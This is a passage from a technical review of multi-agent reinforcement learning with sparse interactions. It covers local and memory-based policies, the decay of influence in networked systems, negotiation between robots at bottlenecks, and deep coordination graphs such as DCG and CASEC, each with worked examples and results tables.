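The Cutoff policy is especially prone to jittering because it assumes that once an agent steps out of view, the other agent will no longer affect it, so it can come straight back without risking a penalty. In a task with a single fixed obstacle, an agent using this policy moved back and forth in front of the obstacle forever and scored 0. With the Amalgam policy, the agent went around the obstacle and scored 70.93, close to the best possible 73.50.

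The Amalgam policy has the opposite weakness when agents benefit from being together. In another task, two agents earn a reward whenever they are side by side, but each can also leave for a while to collect a larger reward alone. Amalgam agents left, ignored each other once apart and never reunited, scoring 202. Cutoff agents planned as if any separation would be permanent, so they stayed together and scored 400. The best possible score was 464.44.

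None of this contradicts the theorems, because their bounds are far too loose at such short ranges to rule it out. But a robot with a short-range camera can't see farther, so it needs a better policy for the range it has.

### Remembering agents that are out of view

The remedy in DeWeese and Qu's 2025 paper separates how far agents see from how far they plan. A group first solves the Cutoff problem for a larger radius, called the thinking radius. When it acts, it fills in positions for the agents it can't see and takes the action the larger plan prescribes. These positions may be guessed at random or recalled from memory, as long as they don't contradict what the group currently sees. The three earlier policies are special cases in which the group always assumes no other agents are nearby.

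The version with memory works as follows:

1. Each agent stores an estimated position for every agent it has seen, along with the time of the last sighting.
2. Agents that meet share their estimates and keep the most recent one for each absent agent.
3. The group adds the absent agents to its picture of the situation, as long as they are within the thinking radius or connected to the group by a chain of such distances.
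4. It works out the best joint action for everyone in the picture and carries out its own part.
5. It predicts the most likely next position of each absent agent, assuming that they carry out theirs. It forgets agents that fall outside the thinking radius.

If movement is deterministic and all the agents start in view, these predictions can be exactly right. Every agent works out the same joint plan from the same starting positions, so each knows what the others are doing even when it can't see them. DeWeese and Qu proved that the policy then approaches the best full-information policy as the thinking radius and the planning horizon grow. Their formal statement omits the condition that movement is deterministic, but their argument depends on it, and one of their simulations shows what can happen without it.

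The general guarantee is no better than the original Cutoff bound. Policies of this kind lose at most $\beta\gamma^{c-1} r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. (The printed theorem omits $r_{\max}$, but the loss must scale with the rewards.) With a discount factor of 0.95, $\beta$ is about 190, which makes this bound roughly ten times as large as the original. The buffer $c$ still depends on how far the agents actually see, and increasing the thinking radius and the horizon without limit lowers $\beta$ by only about 1%. The support for using memory therefore comes from the deterministic result and from simulations. The table shows nine of the eleven simulations.

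| Task | Amalgam | Cutoff | With memory | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for staying together | 202.00 | 400.00 | 464.44 | 464.44 |
| Shared target, visibility radius 25 | 6.74 | −5.38 | 6.74 | 8.85 |
| Shared target, visibility radius 20.5 | −1,087.97 | −1,087.97 | −201.96 | 8.85 |
| Obstacle with a way around it | 70.93 | 0 | 70.93 | 73.50 |
| Obstacle that blocks the route | 0 | 0 | 70.59 | 73.50 |
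| Corridor with two rewards | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,328.05 | 2,405 |
| Chance event out of view | 93.17 | 93.17 | 81.50 | 160.09 |
| Competition from an unseen agent | 8,748.00 | 8,748.00 | 7,932.59 | 8,748.00 |
| Partner meets an unseen obstacle | 2.70 | 2.70 | 0 | 95.66 |

Memory ended the jittering in the corridor only when the thinking radius was large enough. With a radius of 1 or 2, the second agent still earned nothing. With a radius of 3, it moved back and forth over a longer distance, and the team scored 2,070. A radius of 4 gave the score in the table. In the third task, the agents can't see each other until they are close enough to be penalized, so memory can't prevent the first penalty, but it stops them from incurring it repeatedly.

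DeWeese and Qu designed the last three tasks, which break the conditions of the deterministic result, to make memory fail. In the first, an agent out of view takes one of two internal states, with probabilities of 51% and 49%, and its partner tries to match it. The memory policy treats the more likely state as certain. Melo and Veloso's planner LAPSI avoids this mistake by tracking probabilities, though that takes more computation. DeWeese and Qu suggest the simpler fix of forgetting an agent once its estimated position becomes too unreliable.

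The tests used only two or three agents in small worlds built to illustrate a point, except for one simulation with 100 agents. The tests show that memory can prevent jittering, but not how often jittering would occur in a real building.

The 2025 paper also removes a restriction that excluded Melo and Veloso's doorway robots, which affect each other's movements as well as their rewards. The generalized model lets agents affect each other's movements in any way if they are within the dependence radius of each other, or linked by a chain of agents each within that radius of the next. It also allows rewards that the team earns only once every agent is in formation. The loss shrinks at the same exponential rate, but $\beta$ grows with the number of agents. With a discount factor of 0.95, $\beta$ is about twice as large as in the original model for two agents, and more than eight times as large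 for ten.

### Influence in a fixed network

The agents in a power grid or a network of traffic lights don't move, so each agent's neighbours stay the same. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, studied networks in which an agent's next state depends on its own state and action and on the states of its direct neighbours. Their examples include wireless users who share access points and people who can infect their contacts. They measured distance as the number of links between two agents.

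Everyone in a connected network eventually affects everyone else, so no agent is ever fully independent of the rest. But influence takes time to spread. Suppose that two situations differ only in the states and actions of agents more than $\kappa$ links away from agent $i$. The difference needs at least $\kappa+1$ steps to reach $i$, so the two Q-values for agent $i$'s own reward satisfy

$$|Q_i - Q_i'| \le \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}$$

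where $\bar r$ is the largest reward one agent can receive in a step. Qu and colleagues call this the exponential decay property. In general, it can hold with some other constant in front and a different rate $\rho$ in place of $\gamma$.

The argument is nearly the same as for moving agents, except that influence crosses one link per step, while two moving agents can move two cells closer together per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, $\gamma^{\kappa+1}$ falls to 0.01 at 89 links, half the distance required for moving agents.

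The property lets each agent learn Q-values that depend only on the agents within $\kappa$ links. Suppose 100 agents stand in a line, each with four states and two actions. A table for the whole network would need $8^{100}$ entries, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. A table for one agent and those within two links of it needs $8^5 = 32{,}768$, however long the line is. Qu and colleagues proved that their algorithm gets within an error of order $\rho^{\kappa+1}$ of a stationary point, where small changes to the policies bring no further improvement. The policies at such a point may not be the best overall.

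The agents' policies must be local too. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) gives a proof for agents that respond only to their own and their neighbours' states. If an agent responded directly to an agent 50 links away, influence would cross all 50 links in one step.

### When influence fades without discounting

Operators of communication networks often care about long-run average performance, which has no discount factor, so one agent's influence on another may not fade with distance. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* that these problems can encode NP-hard puzzles like graph colouring, so no general guarantee is possible.

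An agent's influence provably decays exponentially with distance in networks where each agent is only weakly affected by its surroundings. Let $C_{ij}$ be the largest change that agent $j$'s current state can make to the probabilities of agent $i$'s next state. $C_{ii}$ also includes the effect of agent $i$'s own action. If $\sum_j C_{ij} \le \rho < 1$ for every agent $i$, influence shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ per link.

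An epidemic illustrates this condition. Suppose every person has four contacts, an infected person recovers with probability 0.3 per step, and each infected contact transmits the disease with probability $\beta$ per step. Each contact contributes $\beta$ to the sum, and a person's own state contributes 0.7, the probability of staying infected, so the sum is below 1 if $\beta$ is below 0.075. With $\beta = 0.05$, an infected person infects fewer than one other on average before recovering, and influence fades by a factor of 0.9 per link. With $\beta = 0.1$, the average can be above one, and the theorem no longer guarantees that influence fades.

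Strictly local interactions can still have distant effects. In an epidemic, infection passes only between neighbours, but an outbreak can cross the whole network. Epidemics were one of the original examples of local structure in 2019, but *Transformer-based Scalable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning For Networked Systems With Long-range Interactions* (Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2025) argues that existing methods are limited in their ability to capture them, or cascading power failures, because they assume that influence decays with distance.

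### Influence depends on the policy

The condition on $C_{ij}$ assumes that agents might take any action, including the one with the greatest effect. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* that this can greatly overstate the influence between agents. In their example, Agent 2's next state is a copy of Agent 1's last action, so in the worst case Agent 1 controls Agent 2 completely. But if Agent 1 chooses "go" with probability 0.5 in one state and 0.6 in the other, changing Agent 1's state changes the probabilities for Agent 2's next state by only 0.1.

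Chakraborty and colleagues therefore split influence into three matrices and combine them:

$$H = E^{s} + E^{a}\,\Pi$$

The entries of $E^s$ measure how strongly one agent's state affects another's next state when all actions stay the same. Those of $E^a$ measure how strongly one agent's action affects another's next state when all current states stay the same. $\Pi$ measures how strongly each agent's choice of action responds to each agent's state. The environment determines $E^s$ and $E^a$, while $\Pi$ depends on the policy. The product $E^a\Pi$ is small when agents hardly respond to changes in state, even if their actions have large effects.

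They also replaced the condition on sums with a weaker one. Influence fades if the spectral radius of $H$ is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which influence grows or shrinks per step in the long run. Suppose that each of two agents has an influence of 0.6 on its own next state, and Agent 1 also has an influence of 0.6 on Agent 2. The influences on Agent 2 add up to 1.2, so the condition on sums fails. But Agent 2 has no influence on Agent 1, so influence can't circulate between them and build up, and the spectral radius is 0.6.

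When there is a discount factor, the two effects multiply. Discounting alone, at a factor of 0.99, takes about 458 links to reduce the decay factor to 0.01. With a spectral radius of 0.5, it falls to that level within about 7 links.

A designer can make influence more local by making the policy more random. In a softmax policy, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{g/\tau}$, where $g$ is the action's score and $\tau$ is the temperature. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the entries of $\Pi$ are at most $L/(2\tau)$, where $L$ is the most that another state can change a score.

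In a simplified case with a single source of influence, suppose that $E^s = 0.3$, $E^a = 1$ and $L = 2$. The bound on $H$ is then $0.3 + 1/\tau$, which is below 1 if the temperature is above about 1.43. At that temperature, an agent choosing between actions with scores of 2 and 0 picks the worse one about 20% of the time. That error rate may be acceptable for a wireless user deciding when to send a packet, but not for a robot deciding whether to enter an occupied doorway.

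Robots that move around a building fail both conditions. Two robots that make the same move from distant cells are certain to end up in different cells, so the influence of a robot's current state on its next state is 1. The spectral radius therefore can't be below 1, however random the policy is. The conditions suit systems whose past states gradually stop affecting them, such as queues that empty and people who recover. For mobile robots, only discounting makes distant agents matter less in these theorems.

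The framework is also not yet a complete learning method. Agents can check whether influence fades fast enough using local messages, but the proposed policy update uses quantities that generally depend on the whole network.

### Is a local policy good enough?

Even if distant agents barely affect the value of a given policy, the best policy might require agents to watch distant parts of the network. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that agents restricted to a neighbourhood of $\kappa$ links can still come close to the global optimum, but the remaining gap shrinks only polynomially in $\kappa$. If it shrank like $1/\kappa$, for example, halving the gap would require doubling the radius.

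*Local Policies for Graph-Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, ICML 2026) proves that if influence between agents is weak enough, by a condition similar to the one on $C_{ij}$, there are policies that use only the states within $m$ links and whose gap to the global optimum shrinks exponentially in $m$. Each extra link then cuts the possible loss by a fixed fraction, so a few links can be enough where influence is weak. The theorem shows that these policies exist, but agents still need a way to find them without solving the problem for the whole network.

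## Interactions between agents with different goals

Two delivery robots from different companies reach a crossroads at the same time. Each has its own goal and reward, and each does better if the other waits. Both may have learned exactly where they have to coordinate, but that doesn't determine which one gives way.

*Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for such encounters at doorways, corridors and intersections. By the survey's definition, an encounter at a bottleneck is a game only if all the routes the robots would choose on their own lead to a conflict. These games usually involve two to four agents. The earlier problem with two passages doesn't qualify, because Robot 1 has an equally good route through the other passage.

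### The crossroads game

Suppose a robot loses 1 in reward if it waits, 10 if it collides, and nothing if it crosses without delay. The table lists Robot 1's reward first.

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes | −10, −10 | 0, −1 |
| Robot 1 waits | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

In two of the game's Nash equilibria, one robot always goes and the other always waits. In a third, each robot goes with probability 0.1. A robot that goes then loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, the same as if it waits, so neither robot gains by changing its behaviour. They collide in 1% of meetings and both wait in 81%. Each loses 1 on average, which is no better than if both always waited.

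Robots that choose separately can easily end up outside all three equilibria. If each plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both go and collide, and if each plays its part in the one the other prefers, both wait. If each picks one of the first two equilibria at random, they collide a quarter of the time and lose 3 each on average. A coin toss that both can see would solve the problem, because neither robot gains by deviating from the result and each loses only 0.5 on average.

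IDMG has robots play a Nash equilibrium inside an interaction area, but this doesn't settle which equilibrium they should play when there are several. CQ-learning robots, which each pursue their own reward, have to rely on habits that form through collisions. Multiple equilibria can also disrupt learning. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) tested agents that learn joint values and play an equilibrium in every state. Learning always converged in a grid game with a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in a game with three.

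A coin toss is an obvious compromise when the robots are in the same position, but people can disagree about what is fair when they aren't. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two players receive 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 and 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. The first option gives the highest total, and the second is best for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin to decide which option both choose gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximizes the product of their rewards.

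Each of these principles is reasonable, but the players need to use the same one. Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately on games of this kind and then paired them. Agents with the same principle did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, while agents with different principles did much worse. Robots from two companies could therefore fail at the crossroads even if each company had given its robots a sensible rule.

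### Negotiation and smaller games

*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning With Unshared Value Functions* (Hu, Gao and An, 2014) introduces NegoQ, an algorithm in which agents settle on an equilibrium by asking each other yes-or-no questions. An agent asks whether the others would accept a joint action, without revealing how much it values that action. If several acceptable joint actions remain, each agent sends the others its favourite, and they use the one sent first. At the crossroads, the robot that sends its message sooner would go first. With two agents, negotiating took about 4 microseconds per state, compared with about a millisecond for computing a Nash equilibrium.

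NegoQ still plays a game in every joint state, even when the agents are far apart. Hu, Gao and An (2015), in *Learning in Multi-agent Systems with Sparse Interactions by Knowledge Transfer*, reduced this work by using what each agent had already learned alone. They proposed three methods:

- Value function transfer starts every joint value at the agent's individual value for the same local state and action. This is a good start in most places but a bad one at a doorway, where it sends both robots in.
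- Selective transfer copies the individual values only in local states where the presence of other agents has changed little.
- Game abstraction leaves agents in such states out of the game. If only two of four robots need to coordinate, the game has 16 joint actions instead of 256.

To measure the change, Hu and colleagues let the agents move at random for 100 episodes and build a model of their surroundings. The distance between two local states $s$ and $s'$ is

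$$d(s,s') = \max_a \left\{ |R(s,a)-R(s',a)| + \gamma\, K_d\big(T(s,a),T(s',a)\big) \right\}$$

where $K_d$ measures how far apart the two distributions of next states are. The change at $s$ is the square root of $\sum_{s'} \big(d(s,s') - \hat d(s,s')\big)^2$, where $\hat d$ is the distance when the agent is alone. Since these distances depend on later states as well as immediate rewards, they can reveal delayed effects that CQ-learning's test misses.

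However, robots that move at random rarely meet, so a hundred random episodes may miss the interactions that matter. Also, because the threshold is a fifth of the largest change found, at least one state counts as changed whenever the models differ, even if only because of sampling noise.

On a map with three robots, the best possible rewards per step were 2.5, 2.0 and 2.0. NegoQ reached 2.3, 1.8 and 1.8 with value function transfer, and 2.2, 1.55 and 1.75 with game abstraction. CQ-learning reached 1.85, 1.75 and 1.5. Game abstraction gave a higher total than CQ-learning, although the second robot did worse. On a four-robot map, game abstraction cut NegoQ's computing time from 410 seconds to 32, but CQ-learning needed only 7.

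Game abstraction has no convergence proof. A later article, *Value Function Transfer for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on N-Step Returns*, criticizes this kind of distance measure for requiring a lot of computation and being unsuitable for large state spaces.

### How NegoSI works

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Interactions by Negotiation and Knowledge Transfer*, combined negotiation with the way CQ-learning detects interactions. In their algorithm, NegoSI, the robots share the environment after training alone, as in CQ-learning:

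1. Each robot follows its individual Q-values. If a move brings an unexpected reward, the robot marks that local state and action as dangerous. The robots exchange their local states and actions and add the joint state to their tables.
2. When a robot later picks a dangerous action, it broadcasts its local state and action. If the robots are in a listed joint state, they negotiate.
3. Each robot finds the value of its best reply to every combination of the others' actions. It takes the lowest of these values as its minimum and accepts every joint action worth at least that much to it.
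4. The robots broadcast the joint actions they accept, along with their values, and keep those that everyone accepts.
5. They drop any joint action whose total value is below the average of the remaining candidates. From the rest, they choose the one where the robots' values differ least, as measured by the standard deviation.
6. They act, with occasional random exploration, and update both their joint and individual values.

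If no joint action is acceptable to everyone, the robots lower their minimums. They put themselves in a random order, and each accepts any joint action worth at least as much to it as what it could guarantee itself if the robots moved in that order. At least one joint action always meets this condition for every robot, and such a joint action is called a meta equilibrium.

In the crossroads game, a robot's best reply is worth −1 if the other goes and 0 if the other waits, so its minimum is −1, and both robots accept every outcome except a collision. The three remaining candidates have totals of −1, −1 and −2. The algorithm eliminates "both wait" because its total is below the average of −1.33. The other two differ only in who waits and have equal standard deviations, so the algorithm takes whichever comes first on the list. This avoids a collision if both robots list the candidates in the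 same order, but the same robot waits every time because the rule balances rewards only within a single meeting.

NegoSI marks a state after a single unexpected reward, without a statistical test like CQ-learning's. This makes detection fast when rewards are deterministic, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. If rewards varied at random, the robots would mark many harmless states. The updates also take the next state's value from the individual table, so NegoSI, like CQ-learning, has difficulty with conflicts that develop over several steps.

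### Starting values for a new joint state

A newly listed joint state needs a value for every joint action. CQ-learning starts these values at zero, while NegoSI estimates them from two sources:

$$Q^J_i(s,a) = Q_i(s_i,a_i) + Q^{CT}_i(s,a)$$

The first term is what the robot learned about its route alone. The second is the penalty for that joint action at the robots' relative position. The robots learned this penalty on an empty practice grid, as in Vrancx and colleagues' transfer method.

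In Zhou and colleagues' example, two robots stand diagonally next to each other. Moving up or right is worth −1 to Robot 1, moving left −5 and moving down −10. Robot 2's two good moves are down and left. The robots learned on the practice grid that they collide if Robot 1 moves up while Robot 2 moves left, or if Robot 1 moves right while Robot 2 moves down. A collision carries a penalty of 10, so each of these pairs is worth −11 to each robot. The other two pairs of good moves, "up" with "down" and "right" with "left", are worth −1 to each robot and are the two equilibria. Without an agreement, robots choosing at random between their good moves would collide half the time.

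The example shows how negotiation prevents an accident, but the robots have no reason to disagree about which equilibrium to choose, because each does equally well in either one.

### Gridworlds and a warehouse

Zhou and colleagues tested NegoSI on four of Melo and Veloso's maps and two new ones. The GWa3 map had three robots and the others had two. Reaching a goal earned 100, a collision or a move off the grid lost 10, and any other step lost 1. The table shows the number of steps in the last of 2,000 episodes, averaged over 50 runs.

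| Map | CQ-learning | Independent, with transfer | NegoQ, with transfer | NegoSI | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 8.91 | 13.11 | 8.36 | 7.48 | 6 |
| SUNY | 10.70 | 10.38 | 12.98 | 10.92 | 10 |
| MIT | 19.81 | 18.67 | 19.81 | 21.29 | 18 |
| Pentagon | 15.32 | 14.18 | 8.55 | 10.30 | 8 |
| GW_nju | 12.65 | 10.94 | 10.95 | 12.11 | 10 |
| GWa3 | 8.65 | 11.40 | 8.31 | 8.87 | 8 |

NegoSI needed the fewest steps only on ISR. It needed fewer steps than CQ-learning on three maps and more on three, and it took 1.2 to 2.8 times as much computing time on every map. It did better on reward, which also accounts for collisions, and earned the most on ISR and GWa3.

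On GW_nju, the NegoSI robots earned 91.39 and 90.09, while the robots using NegoQ with transfer earned 91.27 and 91.25. Zhou and colleagues considered NegoSI's coordination better because one robot always went ahead and the other always avoided it. But NegoQ with transfer produced a higher total and a more equal split.

The simulated warehouse was a grid of 16 × 21 cells, 208 of them free of shelves. Robots had to complete a fixed list of randomly assigned tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested NegoSI only against CQ-learning, because NegoQ would have needed an estimated 4,291 GB of memory for three robots, compared with about 2 MB for the other algorithms.

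| Warehouse test | Steps: CQ-learning | Steps: NegoSI | Computing time: CQ-learning | Computing time: NegoSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 robots, 30 tasks each | 456.9 | 449.9 | 3,606 s | 2,227 s |
| 3 robots, 10 tasks each | 177.3 | 168.7 | 2,814 s | 1,352 s |

The robots needed 1.5% fewer steps in the first test and 4.9% fewer in the second. Zhou and colleagues wrote that robots finished their tasks in 38% and 52% less time, but these figures refer to the time the computer took to run the algorithm. They attributed the saving to CQ-learning's much longer list of joint states, which took longer to search. A faster state lookup might remove much of this advantage.

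The tests don't show how much negotiation contributed, because NegoSI also starts with better values than CQ-learning and keeps updating its individual values. They also don't show how the method performs with more robots. Each robot broadcasts to all the others, and a joint state may include robots that have nothing to do with the conflict. Zhou and colleagues suggested limiting the communication range so that robots add only their neighbours' states.

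### Robots that exaggerate

Zhou and colleagues' robots all ran the same program and reported their preferences truthfully, but robots from competing companies might not. Suppose Robot 1 is carrying something urgent and loses 3 by waiting, while Robot 2 loses 1. If both report truthfully, NegoSI's rule keeps only the joint action in which Robot 2 waits.

Now suppose Robot 2 reports that it would lose 5 by waiting. The reported totals are −5 if Robot 2 waits, −3 if Robot 1 waits and −8 if both do. The first two are above the average of −5.33, so they remain. The reported values are more equal when Robot 1 waits, so the rule selects that option. Robot 2 has avoided a loss of 1 by lying, and Robot 1 has lost 3.

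Agents reveal less with NegoQ, but a dishonest robot can still answer "no" to every joint action in which it waits. Stastny and colleagues likewise assumed that agents know each other's rewards and warned that this may be unrealistic because agents can have reasons to hide their preferences.

An auction could discourage exaggeration, since a robot that bids more to cross first also has to pay more. Chandra and colleagues describe a planning method in which agents bid for paths.

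A robot can also take advantage of others without lying. If it always drives on, a flexible partner does best by always waiting. Stastny and colleagues' remedy lets agents switch to another principle of fairness when they disagree. Switching greatly improved cooperation, but an agent willing to use either of two principles likewise ended up following whichever one its inflexible partner preferred.

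### When partners rarely meet again

Robots that meet often could take turns, or refuse to give way to a robot that never waits, which gives each robot a reason to wait. This incentive is weaker when meetings are rare, because the next meeting is too far off to matter much. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies Q-learners in a donation game, where a player can give up $c$ so that the other receives a larger benefit $b$. Two players can sustain cooperation if each cooperates whenever both made the same choice last time and refuses otherwise. This strategy is stable if the discount factor $\gamma$ is greater than $c/(b-c)$, which is 0.25 when $b = 5$ and $c = 1$.

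The players in Geng and colleagues' study meet in every round. If two robots instead met every $m$ steps, the discount between meetings would be $\gamma^m$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, this discount would stay above 0.25 only if $m$ were 27 or less.

Reputation can replace repeated meetings with the same partner. Agents that help only those with a good reputation can sustain cooperation if $\gamma q > c/b$, where $q$ is the probability of knowing a partner's reputation. A robot that meets some other robot every ten steps then has a reason to cooperate, even if it rarely meets the same one twice. But the robots need a way to share reputations and must be able to notice favours. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that reciprocity becomes more complicated when agents can't fully observe what others do for them.

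The donation game is only partly like the crossroads. In a single donation game, a player always does better by refusing to help, whereas a robot at the crossroads does better by driving on only if the other robot waits. Robots can therefore avoid collisions without reciprocity, but they may need it to share the waiting fairly.

### Recent work on local games

Two recent papers study agents with separate rewards and local connections. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (2026) proves that the relationship between two agents' equilibrium actions weakens exponentially with the distance between them in a network, so local calculations can approximate an equilibrium of the whole game. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) proves that agents' policies converge in a class of games where rewards come from pairs of neighbours and always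 sum to zero. Both papers use fixed networks, but robots that meet at a crossroads are neighbours only briefly.

*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (2026) studies a setting closer to that of robots that keep their preferences private, since players see only their own costs and exchange no information about policies or payoffs. The method relies on a potential, a single function whose change approximates what any player gains by changing its own policy.

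The crossroads game has an exact potential of 0 if both robots wait, 1 if exactly one goes and −8 if both go. Robots that act to increase this potential reach an equilibrium without negotiating, but the potential is the same whichever robot goes, so it gives no reason to favor either one. Chandra and colleagues note that robots in such symmetrical situations can deadlock or move back and forth unless something breaks the symmetry. In *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025), each robot forms an "opinion" about which strategy to use and adjusts it until the robots' choices are compatible.

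## Learning sparse interactions with neural networks

A robot with a camera may never see the same image twice, so a table with one entry per state is useless. A neural network can estimate values for new situations from similar ones it has been trained on. Researchers have used such networks both to learn the values in a coordination graph and to choose its edges. The results need careful reading because in many tests the agents affect each other nearly all the time, and many new methods use a better network as well as a sparser graph.

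### One network for every pair

Sparse cooperative Q-learning stores its values in tables, one for each group of agents that must coordinate. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, replaced the tables with two networks. The first estimates an individual value $f$ for each of an agent's actions, given what the agent has seen and done so far. The second estimates a payoff $g$ for each combination of two agents' actions, given both of their histories. The team's value is

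$$Q(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} f(a_i \mid h_i) + \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E} g(a_i,a_j \mid h_i,h_j)$$

where $h_i$ is a summary of agent $i$'s history and $E$ is the set of edges. Eight agents with six actions each have 1,679,616 joint actions. With an edge between every pair, 48 individual values and 28 × 36 = 1,008 payoffs are enough to give each joint action a value.

The agents choose their actions by passing messages along the edges, as in max-plus. If every pair has an edge, eight agents send 56 messages per round and 100 agents send 9,900. This takes far less computation than comparing all joint actions, but it is a lot of traffic for a slow radio link. A complete graph also has many cycles, so the result is approximate.

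Böhmer and colleagues tested the method with eight predators and eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Two predators that try to catch the same prey together receive a reward of 10, and one that tries alone incurs a penalty. With a penalty of 2, the expected reward for an attempt is positive only if a second predator joins more than one-sixth of the time. Early in training, the potential partner acts at random and is often not next to the prey. Agents that learn only individual values therefore come to leave the prey alone, much like the agents in Claus and Boutilier's game. VDN, which adds up individual values, became unreliable as the penalty rose and failed completely at 1.5. At 2, QMIX and independent learners also scored zero, while the method with a complete graph succeeded in every run.

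Sharing one network among all 28 pairs of predators mattered as much as having edges, because an encounter between any two predators improves the estimates for every pair. When each pair had its own network, learning on the complete graph was far too slow.

Fixed graphs with fewer edges were unreliable. When Böhmer and colleagues connected the predators in a line, a cycle or a star, some runs found a nearly perfect policy while others scored zero. They suggested that in the failed runs, the first successful catches were by pairs of predators not connected by an edge. This is likely, since a line has only 7 of the 28 possible edges. These graphs suit this task poorly because they always connect the same agents, whereas the predators that need to coordinate are whichever two are next to the same prey.

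Böhmer and colleagues also tested the graph on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles in which each agent controls one unit. The graph performed about as well as VDN on almost all maps. They concluded that lacking pairwise values probably doesn't hurt agents in these battles. If so, the benchmark is also poorly suited to finding out which edges matter, though most later work on sparse graphs has used it.

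### Scoring the edges in each state

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, let the graph change at every step. Their method, CASEC, gives each edge a score that measures how much one agent's action can change the pair's payoff:

$$\zeta_{ij} = \max_{a_i} \operatorname{Var}_{a_j}\big[g(a_i,a_j \mid h_i,h_j)\big]$$

Suppose two robots at a doorway have a payoff of −20 if both go and 0 otherwise. If Robot 1 goes, the payoff is −20 or 0 depending on Robot 2, which gives a variance of 100. If Robot 1 waits, the variance is 0. The score of the edge between the robots is the larger variance, 100. When the robots are in different rooms, every payoff should be close to 0, and so should the score. The agents keep a fixed share of the edges with the highest scores and pass messages only along those edges.

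Unlike CQ-learning's t-test, this score distinguishes serious collisions from minor ones, because a penalty ten times as large makes the score a hundred times as high. The score also doesn't depend on how often collisions happen, as long as the network has learned the payoffs correctly.

Dropping an edge with a low score does little harm. If a payoff varies by at most $\varepsilon$ over all combinations of the two agents' actions, leaving out that payoff changes the comparison between any two joint actions by at most $\varepsilon$, so the team loses at most $\varepsilon$ in estimated value. The variance limits $\varepsilon$. With $m$ actions per agent and a score of at most $\zeta$ in both directions, the payoff can vary by no more than $2\sqrt{2m\zeta}$, which is about 0.7 for six actions and a score of 0.01. The losses can add up, though, so dropping 36 of 45 edges with this score could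 in theory reduce the estimated value by about 25.

Wang and colleagues gave a different guarantee, a lower bound on the probability that the two agents choose the same actions after losing their edge. The formula is flawed because it squares a quantity that is already a variance, so measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars changes the bound but not the best actions. The bound is also negative, and therefore useless, when the payoff doesn't depend on the other agent's action, which is exactly when losing the edge can't affect that agent. The simpler argument is a better reason to trust the score.

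A high score doesn't always mean that two agents need to coordinate. If a pair's payoff is 5 whenever Robot 2 moves towards its goal, whatever Robot 1 does, the variance is 6.25, but Robot 2 could store the 5 in its individual value. CASEC discourages this by adding the average variance of the payoffs to the error that training minimizes, which pushes the network to use payoffs only where individual values are not enough.

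### What CASEC gained

Wang and colleagues collected six coordination problems in a benchmark called MACO. The table compares final scores for four ways of choosing edges, averaged over eight runs. The first three used the same variance penalty.

| Task | What the agents must do | Every pair | Random pairs | Highest-scoring pairs | Pairs chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha | Avoid sending radio messages at the same time as a neighbouring island | 49.9 | 37.1 | 49.4 | 25.3 |
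| Pursuit | Catch each prey in pairs | 4.76 | 4.72 | 4.83 | 4.75 |
| Hallway | Reach a goal at the same time as the rest of the group | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Sensor | Scan a moving target with at least two sensors | 0.0 | 15.0 | 25.8 | 7.4 |
| Gather | Meet at one goal, all five together | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Disperse | Send enough of 12 agents to the hospital that needs them | 8.02 | 7.71 | 8.57 | 9.45 |

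Wang and colleagues concluded that most sparse graphs do much better than complete ones, but the table supports this only for Sensor. On four of the other tasks, the two perform almost equally well, and on Disperse the sparse graph does only slightly better. Sparse graphs did learn faster on Aloha and Disperse.

Only Pursuit and Sensor have sparse interactions in the sense of the doorway problem, where agents need each other only briefly and locally. In Aloha, each island always has the same neighbours, and Gather and Disperse involve nearly the whole team at once. So the sparse graph clearly helped in one of the two tasks that suit it.

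The Sensor result also suggests why sparsity helped. Each scan loses 1, and two sensors that scan the same target earn 3, so sensors that never scan score 0. With a complete graph, the sensors never scanned under the variance penalty and reached only 7.4 under a different penalty. Wang and colleagues then varied the number of edges for trained agents. For agents trained with the complete graph and no penalty, changing the number made no difference, so the payoffs they had learned did not influence their actions. Agents trained with a sparse graph did better with more edges. Unnecessary edges therefore seem to harm learning, but once the payoffs are right, the agents can use as many edges as their resources allow.

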